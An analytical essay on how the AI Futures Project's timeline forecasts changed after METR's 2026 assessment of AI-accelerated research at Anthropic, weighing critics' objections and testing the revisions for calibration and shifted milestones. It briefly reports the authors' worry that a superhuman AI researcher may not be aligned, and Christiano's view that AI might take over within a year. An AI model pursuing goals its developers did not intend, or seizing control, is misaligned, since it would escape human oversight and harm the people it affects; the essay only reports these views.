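Suppose, with invented numbers, that a forecaster is 90% sure the model is sound, and that a sound model gives a 4% chance of a reading like METR's. In the other 10% of cases, something outside the model affects the result, and such a reading has a 30% chance. After the reading comes in, the probability of an outside cause rises from 10% to about 45%, so the forecaster should give the filtered model only a little more than half the weight.

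The simple methods offer some protection against this, because they do not use the model's account of how automation feeds back into research. They protect less against errors in the data, because most of them depend on METR's assessment, Anthropic's benchmark scores or its employees' impressions. One unrepresentative year at one company could therefore make several of them wrong together.

### The new forecasts

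After weighing the methods, the update's authors all thought SAR would probably arrive during 2027. Their probabilities for Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. Even the lowest was above the 23% that Kokotajlo, who then had the shortest timelines among them, had given in August for AGI by the end of 2027.

Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, but the authors were calling for one. They argued that companies were not on track to align an SAR (make sure it pursues the goals its developers intend), and that it was urgent to pause or slow the development of the most advanced AI. If governments or companies took that advice, the forecasts would no longer apply.

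The TED-AI figures imply a very short takeoff. Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance of SAR by the end of 2027 and a 50% chance of TED-AI by then. In about five out of seven cases where SAR arrives by that date, AI also goes from automating its own research to matching top experts in practically every field by the end of the year. In December 2025, Lifland's median for the time between automated coding and TED-AI was about 15 months.

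The authors wrote the post in a hurry because they thought the subject urgent. They warned that the modelling might contain errors, but considered it very unlikely that these would undermine the main conclusions. They had been similarly confident in the summer of 2025, when they first replied that titotal's criticisms would not change their forecasts much, and that confidence did not hold up. This time the conclusion did not depend on a single piece of code.

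### Why the August model missed it

Lifland and colleagues looked for the cause of their model's error in both its inputs and its structure. They called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion. One of their leading possible explanations concerned coding by AI that is just short of the Automated Coder (AC).

That stage seems to matter because, in the model's equations, the last coding tasks AI cannot do limit the gains from automating the others. The simplified calculation below uses Lifland's figures from the December model. It assumes that AI supplies unlimited labour on every coding task it can do, and it leaves out any improvement in research taste.

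| Share of coding tasks AI can do | Coding is faster by a factor of | Research is faster by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| 80% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 32 | 1.7 |
| 95% | 89 | 2.0 |
| 98% | 350 | 2.4 |

By Cotra's accounting, overall progress can be 1.7 times as fast only if research goes 2.1 to 2.4 times as fast. If help with coding were the only cause, AI would already have to be doing more than 95% of the coding, which would put it close to AC. In August, even Kokotajlo's median for AC was a year away, so it is not surprising that few of his runs got that far by November.

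That leaves several possible explanations for METR's estimate. AI could be closer to automating coding than the authors thought. It could be contributing good research ideas as well as code. The model could overstate how much the remaining human tasks and limited computing power slow research. Davidson (2026) also left the cause open in *Updates from METR report*, listing stronger help with coding than expected and better performance at AI research among the possibilities.

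These explanations imply different dates. If the gain comes almost entirely from coding, the model's limit on what coding labour can add will cap it. An AI that already had good research taste would be much closer to SAR, which requires it. The final possibility is that AI was not the main cause of the gain.

### Experiment compute as a rival explanation

Karthik Tadepalli, who writes the blog Beyond Imitation, at first largely endorsed METR's findings in an explainer, but then changed his mind. He gave his reasons on 22 November in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026). Two of them concern METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

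METR had ruled out training compute as a major cause of the acceleration, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli thought it extremely likely that Anthropic had increased experiment compute faster than usual, because a company has a strong reason to give its researchers more compute when they become more productive. In Greenblatt's model, if experiment compute grows at twice its usual rate, overall progress becomes 1.24 times as fast, with no change in how much AI helps. Tadepalli concluded that experiment compute probably contributed about as much as AI to the acceleration.

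His example does not quite support that conclusion. If experiment compute multiplied the pace by 1.24, other causes would still have to account for a factor of about 1.6 to produce a doubling. For the two causes to be equally important, each would have to contribute a factor of 1.4, which would require a considerably larger surge in experiments. But the example does show that METR's 20% for everything other than AI, a factor of only 1.15, may be too small.

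Whether AI caused the extra progress also depends partly on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic ran more experiments because AI had made its researchers better able to use them, then AI was an indirect cause. For forecasting, it matters more whether the acceleration can continue. A company can move computing power to experiments only until it has none left to take from other uses, whereas help from AI should keep growing as AI improves. If much of the acceleration came from moving computing power, it would be a poor guide to the pace of progress in 2027.

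Outsiders could settle much of this if they knew how Anthropic's experiment compute had grown, but Anthropic's redactions covered its key research inputs.

### What researchers would give up to keep their AI

Tadepalli also argued that the 80% requires an implausible uplift. In his explainer he had used a figure of 7 for what Greenblatt calls *serial labour acceleration*, in which everyone in effect does everything faster. In Greenblatt's model, a factor of 7 makes overall progress about 1.6 times as fast, close to the authors' 1.7.

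He then worked out what a factor of 7 would imply about Anthropic's preferences. The company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up the best AI models, and it would also rather lose 91% of its experiment compute than give them up. The 98% figure assumes that the speed of research grows only with the square root of the number of researchers. Making everyone seven times as fast then has the same effect as employing 49 times as many researchers, so one forty-ninth of the staff, about 2%, could do as well with AI as all of them without it. Tadepalli suspected that Anthropic's researchers would reject both statements.

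OpenAI had asked its researchers a question of this kind. According to Tadepalli, the median researcher would give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to use the best current AI instead of GPT-5.2. Under the same assumptions, both answers imply a serial labour acceleration of about 1.3. That would speed up overall progress by only 10% to 12%, although he expected the true figure to be somewhat higher.

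The survey used GPT-5.2 as its baseline rather than no AI, so 1.3 is a low estimate of AI's total contribution. Researchers who fell back on GPT-5.2, a capable coding model, would still have a lot of help. If it already made them 1.5 times as fast as with no AI, the total speedup would be about 2. The survey comes closer to measuring how much uplift had grown since late 2025, which is also when Anthropic's acceleration began. Even as a measure of that growth, its answers are far from those in Anthropic's polls.

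The difference might be real, since the two companies have different models and may use them differently, or it might come from how the question was asked. Tadepalli noted that he had written his review of METR's report in eight hours instead of a full working week, which felt like a fivefold speedup, but that this burst of work was not typical of his job. He also suspected that people who say AI makes them 12 times as productive would not say it makes them 1,100% more productive. Asking people about giving up colleagues or computing power makes them consider everything AI does not help with, but this question also has faults, because few researchers have ever had to make such a trade.

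The range of estimates is wide enough to change the conclusion. Cotra's first two steps convert a labour uplift into an overall pace, before diminishing returns reduce it:

| Source of the labour uplift | Uplift | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's survey, as Tadepalli reads it | 1.3 | About 1.1 |
| Kwa's central estimate for Anthropic, July 2026 | 2.5 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
| Tadepalli's earlier explainer | 7 | 1.8 to 2.1 |
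| Anthropic's staff polls, October 2026 | 12 | 2.2 to 2.6 |

Kwa's estimate is based on merged code rather than people's impressions of their own productivity. By this estimate, AI would account for a factor of 1.3 or 1.4, noticeably less than 1.7. But the estimate covers the second quarter of 2026, and the models had improved by October. It also counts only the help from coding agents.

METR treated the staff polls as very loose evidence, so its 80% estimate does not depend heavily on them. Cotra's agreement between 10 and 12 is less impressive if the 12 is greatly exaggerated, and METR's 2025 trial had shown that programmers can badly misjudge how AI affects their speed.

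### Google DeepMind's recovery

Tadepalli thought the gap between the companies with the best internal models and the rest had narrowed. It should have widened if AI's help with research now largely determines how fast a company advances. Earlier in 2026, he and the research firm SemiAnalysis had both dismissed Google DeepMind as a contender. SemiAnalysis pointed to staff leaving the company's reinforcement learning teams and to poor use of its computing power. By November, Google DeepMind's new models, Gemini Carbon and Gemini Neon, were scoring very well on benchmarks, and its published results on automating research looked more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic.

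He took this as evidence that something other than AI uplift still determines which company leads. Google's recovery does suggest that a company can progress quickly without the best internal models. It is weaker evidence about whether AI was speeding up Anthropic, because a follower can copy methods that others have shown to work, and public releases reveal little about companies' internal models. Tadepalli accepted that Google's internal models were probably still behind, but thought that its catching up in public releases counted against the idea that one company's self-improving AI would lock in its lead.

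The recovery also fits METR's lower figure of 1.4 for all developers. If progress sped up across the industry, it may be partly because of changes every company shared, such as new training methods or more spending, though every company was also using AI to write code.

### From research to everything else

Tadepalli's first objection concerned TED-AI. He argued that even if METR was right about everything, its assessment only measured progress towards automating AI research. People who expect AGI to take a long time usually accept that AI may automate this research before then. They doubt that a superhuman AI researcher could quickly produce an AI that matches top experts in law, medicine or management, because that may require data that AI companies lack and nobody can collect quickly.

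He found such a bottleneck plausible but had not studied it enough to argue for it. The objection still weakens the forecast of 35% to 65%, because the authors' model has always been roughest when it converts research ability into general ability. The objection applies less to SAR, which involves only AI research.

Tadepalli said the update predicted superintelligence in 2027, which is a stronger claim than the authors made. Superintelligence is more capable than TED-AI, and the lowest probability any of the authors gave for even TED-AI by the end of 2027 was below 50%.

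His objections about compute and uplift weaken the filtered model most, because it assumes the factor of 1.7. They matter less for the extrapolation of research taste, which still gives a date in 2027 if the recent pace continues, whatever caused it. A critic of that result has to argue either that the pace will fall, perhaps because the supply of experiment compute cannot keep growing so fast, or that benchmark scores are a bad measure of research taste. METR's assessment gives little support to the first argument, since Lorica reported that it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. The second argument is harder to answer, because the benchmarks mostly consist of tasks with checkable results.

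### Other forecasters' estimates

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thought the forecast had moved in the right direction but too far. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), he put the chance of SAR in 2027 at under 50%, "but not so far under 50%". He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to an SAR existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody acted to slow AI down. He disagreed much more with anyone who gave superintelligence in 2027 a negligible chance, which he called a clear mistake.

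He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He wrote that when progress is exponential, small differences in how fast it accelerates can lead to very different dates, and that the observations so far were noisy. He advised making plans that would work whether or not the decisive events came in 2027.

Mowshowitz also doubted that METR's assessment should have changed anyone's view so much. Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing the pace of their internal work for months, and he asked what people had expected METR to find. Tadepalli made the related charge that people were updating asymmetrically.

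Davidson distinguished two conclusions that others had treated as one. He thought the assessment was strong evidence that full automation of AI research would come sooner than he had expected, because AI was both more advanced and improving faster. He considered it only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion, in which progress keeps accelerating after full automation. That requires more capable AI to supply more research labour, the labour to add enough to the total research effort, and the effort to make AI more capable again, all without more computing power. The year's progress is an imperfect test of this loop because Anthropic may also have been expanding its experiments.

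Some people went further than the authors. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, predicted very rapid progress, said AI might take over within six to twelve months, and called for a pause. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030.

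## Whether the revisions were good calibration

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they consider 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. None of the authors' milestones had arrived by early December 2026, so nobody can yet compare the predicted dates with outcomes. But the revisions can still be tested, because a rational forecaster's beliefs should change only in certain ways.

The table gives the whole series. Most of the AGI medians come from the AI Futures Project's history of the forecasts, which reconstructs the oldest from other statements. Dates for other milestones are in a separate column because they aren't comparable with the AGI dates.

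| Date | Forecaster | AGI median | Other milestone | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Kokotajlo | About 2070 | | Not recorded |
| Early 2020 | Kokotajlo | About 2050 | | Not recorded |
| November 2020 | Kokotajlo | | "Point of no return": 2030 | Not recorded |
| 2021 | Lifland | | Transformative AI: 2060 | Thought people in AI safety leaned towards early dates |
| August 2021 | Kokotajlo | 2029 | | Not recorded |
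| July 2022 | Lifland | | Transformative AI: 2050 | Had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks |
| December 2022 | Kokotajlo | 2027 | | Not stated, but he had just joined OpenAI |
| January 2024 | Lifland | 2038 | | Probably faster progress than expected, such as GPT-4 |
| Mid-2024 | Lifland | 2035 | | Partly time spent with people who expected AGI sooner |
| December 2024 | Lifland | 2032 | | Early model results, RE-Bench scores |
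| February 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2028 | | Benchmarks-and-gaps argument |
| April 2025 | Lifland | 2031 | SC: 2030 | The two April models |
| July 2025 | Lifland | 2033 | | Model corrections, downlift |
| August 2025 | Kokotajlo | End of 2029 | | Model corrections, slightly slower progress |
| November 2025 | Kokotajlo | 2030 | | Progress slower than in the scenario |
| November 2025 | Lifland | 2035 | | Early results from the new model |
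| December 2025 | Kokotajlo | December 2030 | AC: late 2029 | New model |
| December 2025 | Lifland | January 2035 | AC: mid-2032 | New model, allowance for errors |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo | Mid-2029 | AC: mid-2028 | Faster time-horizon growth, Opus 4.6 |
| April 2026 | Lifland | Mid-2033 | AC: mid-2030 | Faster time-horizon growth |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo | November 2028 | AC: November 2027 | Uplift and revenue methods |
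| August 2026 | Lifland | | AC: January 2030 | Uplift and revenue methods |
| August 2026 | Halstead | | AC: January 2029 | His first forecast |
| November 2026 | All the update's authors | | SAR: during 2027 | METR's assessment of Anthropic |

### What rational updating requires

A rational forecaster's probability that an event will happen by a fixed date should not drift in a predictable direction, because someone who expects to raise it next month already has a reason to raise it today. It can rise or fall with the news, but the average of the probabilities the forecaster might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is, must equal the present probability.

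Medians don't have to follow this rule. Suppose a milestone has a 20% chance of arriving each year until it arrives, and the forecaster learns only whether it has arrived.

| | Chance of arrival by the end of year 3 | Median, in years from the start |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 48.8% | 3.1 |
| A year later, if it has arrived (20% likely) | 100% | The actual date, less than 1 |
| A year later, if it hasn't (80% likely) | 36% | 4.1 |

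The probability follows the rule, since 20% of 100 plus 80% of 36 is 48.8. The median moves a year later in four cases out of five and two to three years earlier in the fifth. On average it moves about three months later, even though the forecaster has made no mistake.

This effect is too small to explain the delays of 2025. Suppose in April 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 4% chance of arriving before the end of the year, and about a 15% chance of arriving in each year around 2028. If the rest of 2025 then passed without AGI, that alone would have moved his median about seven weeks later. His median actually moved two and a half years later, so nearly all of the change came from what he learned about AI and the models.

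The example also doesn't excuse Kokotajlo for expecting, in December 2025, that his next revision would move his forecast earlier, because time passing without AGI could only have pushed his median later. He may have deliberately left his private information out of the published forecast, but then the published number wasn't quite what he believed.

The direction of the changes also suggests that the authors reacted too slowly. If we count November and December 2025 as one change, each author changed his forecast ten times and reversed direction only twice. Kokotajlo moved earlier four times, later three times, then earlier three times. Lifland moved earlier five times, later twice, then earlier three times. If each direction were a coin toss, the chance of two or fewer reversals in one author's series would be only 9%.

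A run like this can occur when a forecaster updates on the same news in several steps. Lifland, for example, changed his model in May 2025, and he and Jurkovic noted in their supplement at the time that Lifland's timelines had become "noticeably but not greatly" longer. He didn't record a new AGI median until July. The 9% figure shouldn't be taken too literally, because a rational forecaster can make many small moves in one direction, balanced by a rare large one in the other. The two series also aren't independent, because the authors shared models and evidence.

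### Whether the probabilities moved too much

The economists Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin devised a test that uses the size of the changes. It measures uncertainty about a yes-or-no event as p(1 − p), where p is the probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero once the answer is known. For a rational forecaster:

expected sum of (change in p)² = expected fall in p(1 − p)

The equation follows from the no-drift rule. Suppose a probability changes from p to q. Because the average of q must be p, the average of (q − p)² is the average of q², minus p². Uncertainty is p − p² before the change and q − q² after it, so its average fall is also the average of q², minus p². Since the two sides are equal for each change, their totals over several changes are equal too.

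In the example of the yearly 20% chance, the expected squared change over the first year is 0.2 × 0.512² + 0.8 × 0.128² ≈ 0.066. Uncertainty starts at about 0.250 and falls by the same amount on average, to 0.184.

A forecaster who goes from 50% to 20% and back to 50% has moved by 0.18 on this measure and is no less uncertain than before. Someone whose forecasts regularly move more than their uncertainty falls is reacting to noise, and someone whose forecasts regularly move less is learning too slowly.

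To apply the test to Kokotajlo, we need to know how likely he thought the same event was at several different times. The best event to use is AGI arriving by the end of 2027, but he published only some of those probabilities, so we have to estimate the rest from his medians.

| Date | Chance of AGI by the end of 2027 | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 55% | Guess from a median of 2027 |
| April 2025 | 42% | Guess from a median of 2028 |
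| August 2025 | 28% | Guess from a median at the end of 2029 |
| December 2025 | 19% | Straight line between 9% by the end of 2026 and 50% by December 2030 |
| April 2026 | 25% | Published |
| August 2026 | 23% | Published |
| November 2026 | 35% to 65% | Published range for all the update's authors |

If Kokotajlo's November figure was 50%, the squared changes add up to about 0.12, while his uncertainty is almost the same as in January 2025. At the ends of the November range, the sum of the squared changes still exceeds the fall in uncertainty, by about 0.04 at 35% and 0.2 at 65%. On these numbers, his beliefs moved more than they should have.

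This is weak evidence, because the equation holds only on average over many forecasts, and one series can easily show too much movement by chance. The rise from 23% to 50% accounts for 60% of the total movement, and a rational forecaster who starts at 23% could reach 50% up to 46% of the time. If it happened more often than that, the average later probability would be above 23%, and the forecaster should have started higher. Also, four of the seven numbers are estimates. Since August the authors have assumed that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so the forecasts aren't all of quite the same event.

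The size of the revisions suggests that the authors overreacted to new evidence, but the run of revisions in the same direction suggests that they underreacted. Both can be true if they responded too slowly to gradual evidence and then too strongly to a single report.

### Later medians and earlier intervals

If the authors' uncertainty was realistic, their later medians should usually have stayed within their earlier 80% intervals. They did up to August 2026. In December 2025, Lifland's interval for the Automated Coder (AC) ran from mid-2027 to 2085, and his next two medians were mid-2030 and January 2030. Kokotajlo's forecast that month implied a roughly 85% chance that AGI would arrive between 2027 and 2050, and his next medians were mid-2029 and November 2028.

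Such wide intervals are easy to stay inside. A median should also shift less than the outcome might differ from it, because the outcome can fall anywhere in the distribution, while the median changes only as evidence arrives.

Lifland's November revision is harder to reconcile with good calibration. In August he gave a 10% chance of AC by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. A straight line between those points gives about 18% by the end of 2027. Less than three months later he thought a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) would probably arrive in 2027. An SAR has to be able to do all of a company's coding, so his chance of AC by the end of 2027 must have risen from about 18% to over 50%. A rational forecaster can make a rise that large at most 36% of the time, so it could have been bad luck. But his August range made little allowance for news that came so soon afterward.

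Lifland's older forecasts show a similar pattern over a longer period. In 2021 he accepted an estimate that gave transformative AI a slightly more than 10% chance of arriving by 2036 and about a one in three chance of not arriving this century. By July 2022 he had raised the chance for 2036 to about 20%, and in mid-2024 his AGI median was 2035, a date near the early end of his 2021 distribution. He had been correcting for the tendency of people in AI safety to expect AGI soon, and he appears to have overcorrected.

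### Kokotajlo's list of evidence to watch

In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 announcement, Kokotajlo listed the information he would look for and, in most cases, whether it would lengthen or shorten his timelines. Stating this in advance makes it harder to invent a reason for a revision afterward.

He wrote that he would expect AGI sooner if benchmark trends, especially time horizons, continued at their current pace or accelerated, but he thought a slowdown in the next year or two was more likely than not. The trend continued in early 2026, and in April he moved his AC median about a year and a half earlier.

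He set numerical thresholds for AI revenue. If it grew fourfold or more in 2026, that would be evidence for earlier dates, and if it doubled or less, for later ones. In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Anthropic's annualised revenue was above $10 billion and still growing tenfold a year. Anthropic is only one company, but it was large enough for its growth to count as evidence, and he moved his dates in the direction he had announced.

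He followed the list less strictly on coding uplift. In December he said that once there was a *reliable* trend in uplift, he would refit the model to it and might rebuild the model around it. He wanted a high-quality study every six months. In August he followed through by giving uplift about half the weight in his forecast, but on weaker evidence than he had asked for. The trend came mainly from surveys of Anthropic's own staff, one of which had six usable answers.

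Another item on his list was how much AI systems gain from extra time on a task compared with people. He said this could be a big update in either direction. No such result appears in the April or August revisions, so this item remains untested.

He also predicted that little empirical evidence about takeoff speeds would appear over the next year, and that arguments about modelling would matter more. Within eleven months, METR had measured an acceleration inside Anthropic and attributed most of it to AI. Experts disagree about how much this finding reveals about takeoff after full automation, but it affected the authors' forecasts more than any modelling argument did that year.

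The list therefore supports the direction of Kokotajlo's revisions. It can't show whether they were the right size, because he never said how many months a given result should shift his median. Fourfold revenue growth could have justified a shift of two months or two years.

### Lifland's allowance for unknown errors

Lifland has regularly set his forecasts later than his models' results, mainly because the models might contain mistakes he hadn't found. In December 2025 this adjustment looked like good judgement, because the new model's date for a superhuman coder (SC) was closer to his April forecast than to the older model's date.

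That comparison depended on the new model being right. By November 2026 he expected an SAR, a harder milestone than SC, in 2027. If that forecast is correct, both his allowance in April 2025 and the year and a half he added to AC in December 2025 made his dates less accurate. The uncorrected time-horizon model, with its median of August 2027, would have been closer than either his own forecast or the repaired models, but by luck, since it reached that date through known errors.

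The possibility of unknown mistakes is a good reason to widen a distribution, but it justifies a later median only if such mistakes usually make the dates too early. Lifland had some evidence for this in 2025, since the bug in the speedup calculation and the neglect of diminishing returns had both made SC arrive too soon. Models also tend to leave out practical steps that take time. But other errors made the dates too late. The authors concluded that they had given too little probability to accelerating time horizons, and the August 2026 model gave less than a 4% chance to the speedup that METR's assessment implied.

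In December 2025, Kokotajlo kept his model's median and widened the distribution on both sides, which treated possible errors more evenly. But he also wrote that he felt he should err on the side of caution, which for him meant "pushing towards somewhat longer timelines". Such caution doesn't make a date more accurate, though it may protect a forecaster from looking foolish.

### Whether the numbers are too unstable to use

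Between April 2025 and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI went from 2028 to December 2030 and back to November 2028. It moved four and a half years in total and ended less than five months from where it began. Anyone who had changed a long-term plan with each revision would have wasted a lot of effort.

Part of the instability comes from reporting a single date, because, as Mowshowitz warned, small changes in acceleration can move that date a long way. The probabilities moved less. By the estimates above, Kokotajlo never put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below about 19%. A one in five chance of something so important is enough to justify preparing, so a government deciding whether to prepare for AGI within a few years should have reached the same answer at every revision.

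Other decisions depend more on the date. The authors called for an urgent pause in November 2026 because they expected an SAR in 2027. A pause has serious downsides, and the case for starting one immediately is much weaker if the SAR arrives in 2032. A year before that call, the same group was moving its medians later, so readers have good reason to ask for more than one forecast before acting.

Stability alone wouldn't make the forecasts trustworthy, because a forecast can stay the same for years and still be wrong. The AI Futures Project notes that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, has since 2001 given AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and that the inventor Ray Kurzweil has since 1999 predicted human-level AI by 2029. Both dates now look plausible. But the roboticist Hans Moravec, who also estimated the computing power that AGI would need, predicted in 1988 that it would arrive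 in 2010, and kept that date until 1999, when he moved it to 2040.

The authors' swing of two and a half years is modest compared with how far forecasts based on detailed models have moved. Cotra's 2020 estimate, based on the computing power needed to train a human brain, had a median of 2050. A later model by Davidson gave 2040 when he built it. With newer data on computing power and algorithms, the same model gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, a shift of about a decade.

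### Whether the authors should have moved sooner

Mowshowitz objected to the timing of the November revision more than to its direction. He wrote that many of the updates felt like people "fixing their failure to update previously", and he asked whether they were really so sensitive to the exact points on one graph. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, had written the day before the authors' update that the doubled pace, which fitted the companies' own statements, "seems like what has been obviously happening". (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.)

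The no-drift rule shows what his charge amounts to. Suppose Kokotajlo's chance of AGI by the end of 2027 rose from 23% to 50% because of METR's report, and would have fallen to 15% if METR had found little acceleration. Then his August forecast makes sense only if he gave a report like the actual one a 23% chance. If he should have given it 70%, as someone who found the result obvious might say, his August figure should already have been about 40%:

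0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 15% ≈ 40%

Some evidence supports Mowshowitz. In August the authors still assumed in their model that the Epoch Capabilities Index was rising by 15 points a year. Anthropic's models had been gaining about 29 points a year since October 2025 on the company's own version of the index. Anthropic also said publicly in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal. In April the authors had given only a little weight to the views of company researchers who expected automated research sooner than the authors did.

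Looking back over 18 months, Todd found that someone who assumed that what AI company leaders predicted for the next six months would take six to 18 months "would have done pretty well". Critics had accused his March 2025 article on AGI by 2030 of accepting company hype, but its figures for the end of 2026 turned out too low. This suggests that forecasters should have discounted the companies' statements without dismissing them.

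The authors had good reasons to discount them, though. AI companies benefit when investors believe that progress is fast, and METR's 2025 trial had found that programmers could be wrong even about whether AI was helping them. METR examined internal data that the authors had not seen. People who already trusted the companies may not have been surprised by the result, but it was reasonable for those who didn't to change their minds when an outside organisation reached a similar conclusion. Mowshowitz's charge is most convincing on the benchmark trend, which didn't depend on anyone's impressions.

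His own forecast for SAR in 2027 was also less extreme than theirs, so he was asking them to revise earlier and by less. A forecaster who followed his advice would have had a smoother series of forecasts, with less of the movement that the Augenblick and Rabin test penalises.

### Whether early dates get an easier hearing

Tadepalli made nearly the opposite complaint, that people's updates are "suspiciously asymmetric". He said people reacted to METR's report by posting that they felt physically ill. He was criticizing the wider community that follows AI timelines, but his complaint can be checked against the authors' record.

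Judging by the size of their revisions, Kokotajlo and Lifland showed no preference for early dates before November 2025. Kokotajlo moved his AGI median later by about three and a half years between January and December 2025, then earlier by about two years by August 2026. Lifland moved his later by four years between April and November 2025, then earlier by about a year and a half in April 2026. They paid critics whose corrections made their dates later, and published the results.

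The speed of their responses fits Tadepalli's complaint better. Titotal published his critique in June 2025, and the authors first said it wouldn't significantly change their overall median. Lifland revised his forecast in July, but their full reply and the new model didn't come out until December. METR published its assessment on 5 November 2026, and the authors made a much larger revision five days later, despite the assessment's redactions.

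Some of the difference is practical. Rebuilding a model takes months, while selecting the simulation runs that match a new number takes days, and Lifland and colleagues were hurrying because the subject was urgent. If an SAR is coming in 2027, a warning that arrives six months late is much less useful, whereas a report that AGI is further away can usually wait. This justifies publishing an early date sooner, but not giving it a higher probability.

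Their usual adjustments also made their forecasts later. Lifland added time for unknown errors at every full revision from April 2025 to August 2026, and Kokotajlo lengthened his estimate of the doubling time for uplift, partly out of respect for forecasters who thought uplift was growing more slowly. These choices would be hard to explain if the authors had been favouring early dates throughout. Tadepalli's charge fits their reaction to one report much better than it fits the whole series of revisions.

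## Whether the goalposts moved

Moving the goalposts means changing what counts as success so that a failed forecast looks right. Revising a forecast is different because anyone can still score both the old and new numbers. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance of snow by Friday, then lower it to 40% on Wednesday. The forecaster would move the goalposts by claiming on Saturday that a heavy frost was close enough to snow.

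The authors' changing dates for AGI are changes of forecast, because the milestone stayed the same. None of their deadlines had passed either, so there was no failure to hide. But they also changed what they were forecasting:

| Change | Effect | Can old and new dates be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025: Automated Coder (AC) replaces superhuman coder (SC) as the headline milestone | Easier to reach, so the forecast is harder to fail | Only through the model, which dates both |
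| December 2025: a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) no longer has to be fast and numerous | Easier to reach | Not with dates from April 2025 |
| August 2026: forecasts assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible | A deliberate slowdown no longer counts against the forecast | Only roughly |
| November 2026: SAR replaces AC as the headline milestone | Harder to reach, so the forecast is easier to fail | Yes, with the August forecast of SAR |

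### From superhuman coder to superhuman researcher

An SC has to supply at least 900 times as much raw labour as the company's engineers (30 times the number, each 30 times as fast), whereas an AC only has to match its coders. The AI Futures Project acknowledged in a footnote to its December announcement that AC has "a weaker efficiency requirement". One of the authors told a forum reader that the team was switching because AC seemed more appropriate, which explains little. A better explanation is that both factors of 30 in the definition of SC are arbitrary, and a company could stop needing programmers long before its agents were that fast.

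The switch from SC to AC could have hidden part of the delay. With Lifland's inputs, the April model's median for SC was August 2027, and the December model's median for AC was late 2030, a little over three years later. But the authors also gave the new model's date for SC in the announcement, choosing a comparison that showed a delay of about five years and made their old model look worse.

Lifland's own forecasts are easier to misread because the milestone changed from SC to AC. His median for SC in April 2025 was 2030, and his median for AC in December was mid-2032, which looks like a delay of two years. But the new model puts SC one and a half to two years after AC, so on a like-for-like basis his forecast moved nearly four years. His AGI median moved by a similar amount over the same period, three and a half years, so the AGI medians are the better record of how far he changed his mind.

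The change to SAR got less attention. In April 2025, an SAR had to match the company's best researchers sped up 30 times and made 30 times as numerous. Since December, it has only had to match the productivity of the best researchers.

Lifland and colleagues titled their November update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Its milestone was weaker than the April 2025 milestone of the same name, although "After All" suggests a return to the original forecast. An AI that matched the company's best researchers at ordinary human speed would satisfy the November forecast without being a superhuman AI researcher (SAR), or even a superhuman coder (SC), by the original definitions. The gap might be short, since such an AI could work on making itself faster and cheaper. Still, anyone who scores the scenario in 2028 should use the definitions it was published with.

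Replacing AC with SAR as the headline made the forecast more likely to fail, because the authors were now forecasting a harder milestone for an earlier date. If 2027 ends without an SAR and nobody has slowed AI down, that will count against all of the update's authors.

### The condition added in August 2026

Lifland and colleagues explained in August that they had been unclear about whether their forecasts allowed for slowdowns. Their published notes implied that the forecasts did, but some of the authors had been assuming there would be none. They decided it was more informative to forecast how fast AI could arrive if nothing slowed it down, and they edited the notes to match.

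The confusion dates from the original forecast in 2025. Lifland and Jurkovic assumed there would be no deliberate slowdown, but they also meant their all-things-considered forecast to account for influences such as geopolitics and the wider economy.

A condition of this kind raises the probability of an early date. Suppose a forecaster gives SAR a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2027 if nobody slows AI down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If a slowdown is 20% likely, the overall chance is 58%:

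0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 10% = 58%

Someone who switched from publishing the overall figure to the conditional one could report a figure 12 percentage points higher without learning anything new. Since the authors didn't record who had assumed what, nobody can tell how much of the August shift came from the new condition. The condition can't explain much of the November revision, because the forecasts before and after that revision both assumed no deliberate slowdown.

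The condition may also remove some of the uncertainty that had made the authors' medians later than 2027. In spring 2025, the project's review of reactions to *AI 2027* gave a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest as examples. If each had an independent 30% chance, the scenario could reasonably leave out each one, yet the chance of at least one happening would be 66%. The forecast would now exclude public pressure that led to regulation. Whether it would also exclude a crash or a war depends on how literally one reads "technically feasible".

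Taken very literally, the phrase could excuse almost any late date, because companies always use some of their computing power for customers instead of research. The November wording, "no substantial deliberate slowdown", is easier to check, but people could still disagree about whether, for example, holding back a model for three months of safety tests counts as one.

The authors have good reason to attach some condition to their forecast, since they are campaigning for a pause. A doctor who predicts that a patient will die without an operation isn't wrong if the patient has the operation and lives. But if governments impose a pause, nobody will find out whether an SAR would have arrived in 2027, and the people who lose out from the pause will have to take the forecast on trust.

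### The critics' case

Lifland told AXRP that the authors chose to write a scenario partly because it is a good way to reach a wide audience and "feels more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. Almost a million people visited the website within a few weeks. They all saw 2027 in the title, and the front page carried no clear statement about later medians until November 2025.

The authors' advice hardly depended on when they expected AGI. In January 2026, when their median forecasts were at their latest, they still wrote that AGI might come soon and that people should prepare for that. By August they had published a plan for international control of AI and a proposal for American regulation, and in November they called for a pause. A critic can reasonably ask what evidence would have led them to say the matter was less urgent.

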